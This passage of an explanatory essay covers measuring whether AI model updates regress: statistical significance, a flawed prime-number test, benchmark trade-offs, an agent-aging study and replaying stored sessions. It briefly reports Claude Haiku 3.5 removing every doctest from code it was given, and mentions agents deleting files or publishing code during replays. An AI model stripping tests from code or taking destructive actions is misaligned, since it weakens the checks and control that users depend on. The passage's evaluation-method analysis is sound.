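Even if both runs used the same 60 tasks, the verdict would depend on how the individual tasks changed. If nine tasks got worse and none got better, the p-value is 0.004. If 15 got worse and six got better, it is 0.08. If the first score did come from five passes in six tasks, it is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 36% to over 99%. Until the results for the shared tasks are available, the 15-point fall shouldn't count as evidence that Opus 4.6 got worse.

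Rerunning identical tasks can mislead if they all have the same correct answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that can't recognise primes would drop from 100% to zero if it switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime".

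The researchers later added an equal number of composite numbers, and accuracy on the enlarged test fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If the results for the primes stayed the same, the March snapshot was right about roughly 70% of the composite numbers and the June snapshot about nearly all of them, though the June snapshot still got nearly all the primes wrong. GPT-4 did get worse at this task, falling to about the accuracy of random guessing, but the original figures made a change in its preferred answer look like the loss of nearly all its ability.

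*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports a similar shift in how models treat tests written inside the code they are given. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests (small tests in a Python function's description), Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A handful of tasks is enough to detect a change from 100% to 0%, but a benchmark that checks only whether the code works might miss it.

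An update can look like an improvement on one score and a regression on another. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, the pass rate rose with each of three Codex versions. But the share of patches that broke a previously passing test went from 28.1% for Codex 5.3 to 36.7% for Codex 5.4, then fell to 23.6% for Codex 5.5. A user who mostly adds features would call 5.4 an improvement, while one who maintains a large existing codebase might call it a regression.

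All these scores leave out much of what users care about. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench's automated grader with the decisions of maintainers. The share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the grader, after METR adjusted both for the results of the original human-written patches. An update that made an agent's code harder to read could reduce the share that maintainers would merge without changing the share that passes the grader.

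### A test of agents over ten sessions

Most benchmark tasks start from a clean state, but users often complain about agents that have worked on a project for weeks. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) tests how reliability changes as an agent accumulates history. In the Claude Code part of the study, the agent builds a small note-taking program over ten blocks of work and has to carry its knowledge from one block to the next in files it writes itself. Early on it has to add a field to every note, and later it has to move all the notes from separate files to a database. PyTest, a Python testing tool, then checks the program.

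At the end of the runs, Sonnet 4.6 had a PyTest score of 0.82 (standard deviation between runs 0.05) and Opus 4.7 had 0.67 (0.07). The difference is 15 percentage points, or 18% of Sonnet's score. Each run used the same model from start to finish, so the difference isn't a drop after a switch from one model to the other. The researchers also pinned the client version and turned off automatic updates and hidden memory features, so the harness probably doesn't explain the difference.

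The sample is small. The paper describes three runs each for selected conditions, and if that applies here, the p-value is about 0.04. That is weak evidence for a comparison picked from a table with seven agents and several measures. But a separate set of runs gives some support, with 0.87 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Opus 4.7. This comparison is also closer to what users mean by an update, since the models are successive versions in one family.

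The researchers then told Opus 4.7 to read at least two files before it answered any question about the project. This fixed most of the memory problem, raising its recall of earlier facts from 0.68 to 0.91. It helped the code much less: the PyTest score rose only from 0.65 to 0.70, and the program still failed in the last two blocks, after the move to the database. The researchers didn't test Opus 4.6 with the same instruction, and it might have improved just as much.

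The models rank differently on other tasks. *SWE-Chain* (2026) measures how well agents take a software package through successive releases, which also requires them to build on their own earlier code. Opus 4.7 implemented 58.3% of the required changes, compared with 38.8% for Opus 4.6 and 34.4% for Sonnet 4.6. The rankings may differ because the note-taking project depends more on the agent's own notes. A user deciding whether to update should probably test the models on tasks that resemble their own work rather than rely on either ranking.

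Testing an actual switch requires changing the model partway through. Zhu, Ro and colleagues describe a way to do this for an agent's memory. One model maintains the memory up to a certain session, then another takes over. A control run with the same history keeps the first model throughout. Facts that survive only in the control run count as losses from the switch. The model that answers the questions stays the same, so the design covers only part of what happens when a user switches models mid-project.

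### Replaying stored sessions

A user can take the fixed tasks from their own transcripts. They restore the project to its state at the start of an old session, send that session's first prompt to both versions of the model, and compare the results. This tests both versions on the user's real work instead of somebody else's benchmark.

The transcript alone isn't enough to recreate a task's starting point. It records the code branch, but the user's uncommitted changes may be lost, and outside services and software packages may have changed since. Later commits also have to be hidden from the agent, because they may contain the solution. If the project is public, the newer model may have seen that solution in training. Since an agent can delete files or publish code during a replay, it needs an isolated copy of everything it could damage.

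A replay soon diverges from the recorded session. If each turn has a 5% chance of taking a materially different course, 36% of replays will still match the original after 20 turns and 8% after 50. Once a replay diverges, the recorded tool results no longer apply, because they came from commands the new agent didn't give. Running the tools for real solves this, but the user's later messages were still replies to what the old agent did. "No, use the other file" makes no sense if the new agent chose the right file. Somebody has to write new replies, or the comparison has to stop where the user first stepped in.

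The old version would also depart from the recorded sessions, so it needs a fresh run too. Suppose a user picks 20 sessions in which the new version failed and reruns them with only the old one. If both versions fail 30% of the time on such work, the old version will succeed in about 14 of the 20 and look far better than the new one. Rerunning the new version would also produce about 14 successes.

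Replaying a single turn avoids the divergence. The user gives each version the conversation up to just before, say, the agent deleted a directory, and samples its next action many times without executing any of them. If one version proposes the deletion 5% of the time and the other 15%, about 140 samples from each would usually reveal the difference. The same comparison in ordinary sessions could take years if the situation arises only once a month.

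The result applies to one moment in a conversation that one version wrote, though. The overall failure rate depends on two probabilities:

failure rate = P(reaching the situation) × P(failing once there)

A single-turn replay measures only how often the agent fails once it is in a given situation. If the new version fails three times as often at that point but gets into the situation a third as often, its failure rate is the same as before. Estimating how often each version gets into the situation requires running complete sessions with both, so that each agent deals with the results of its own actions.
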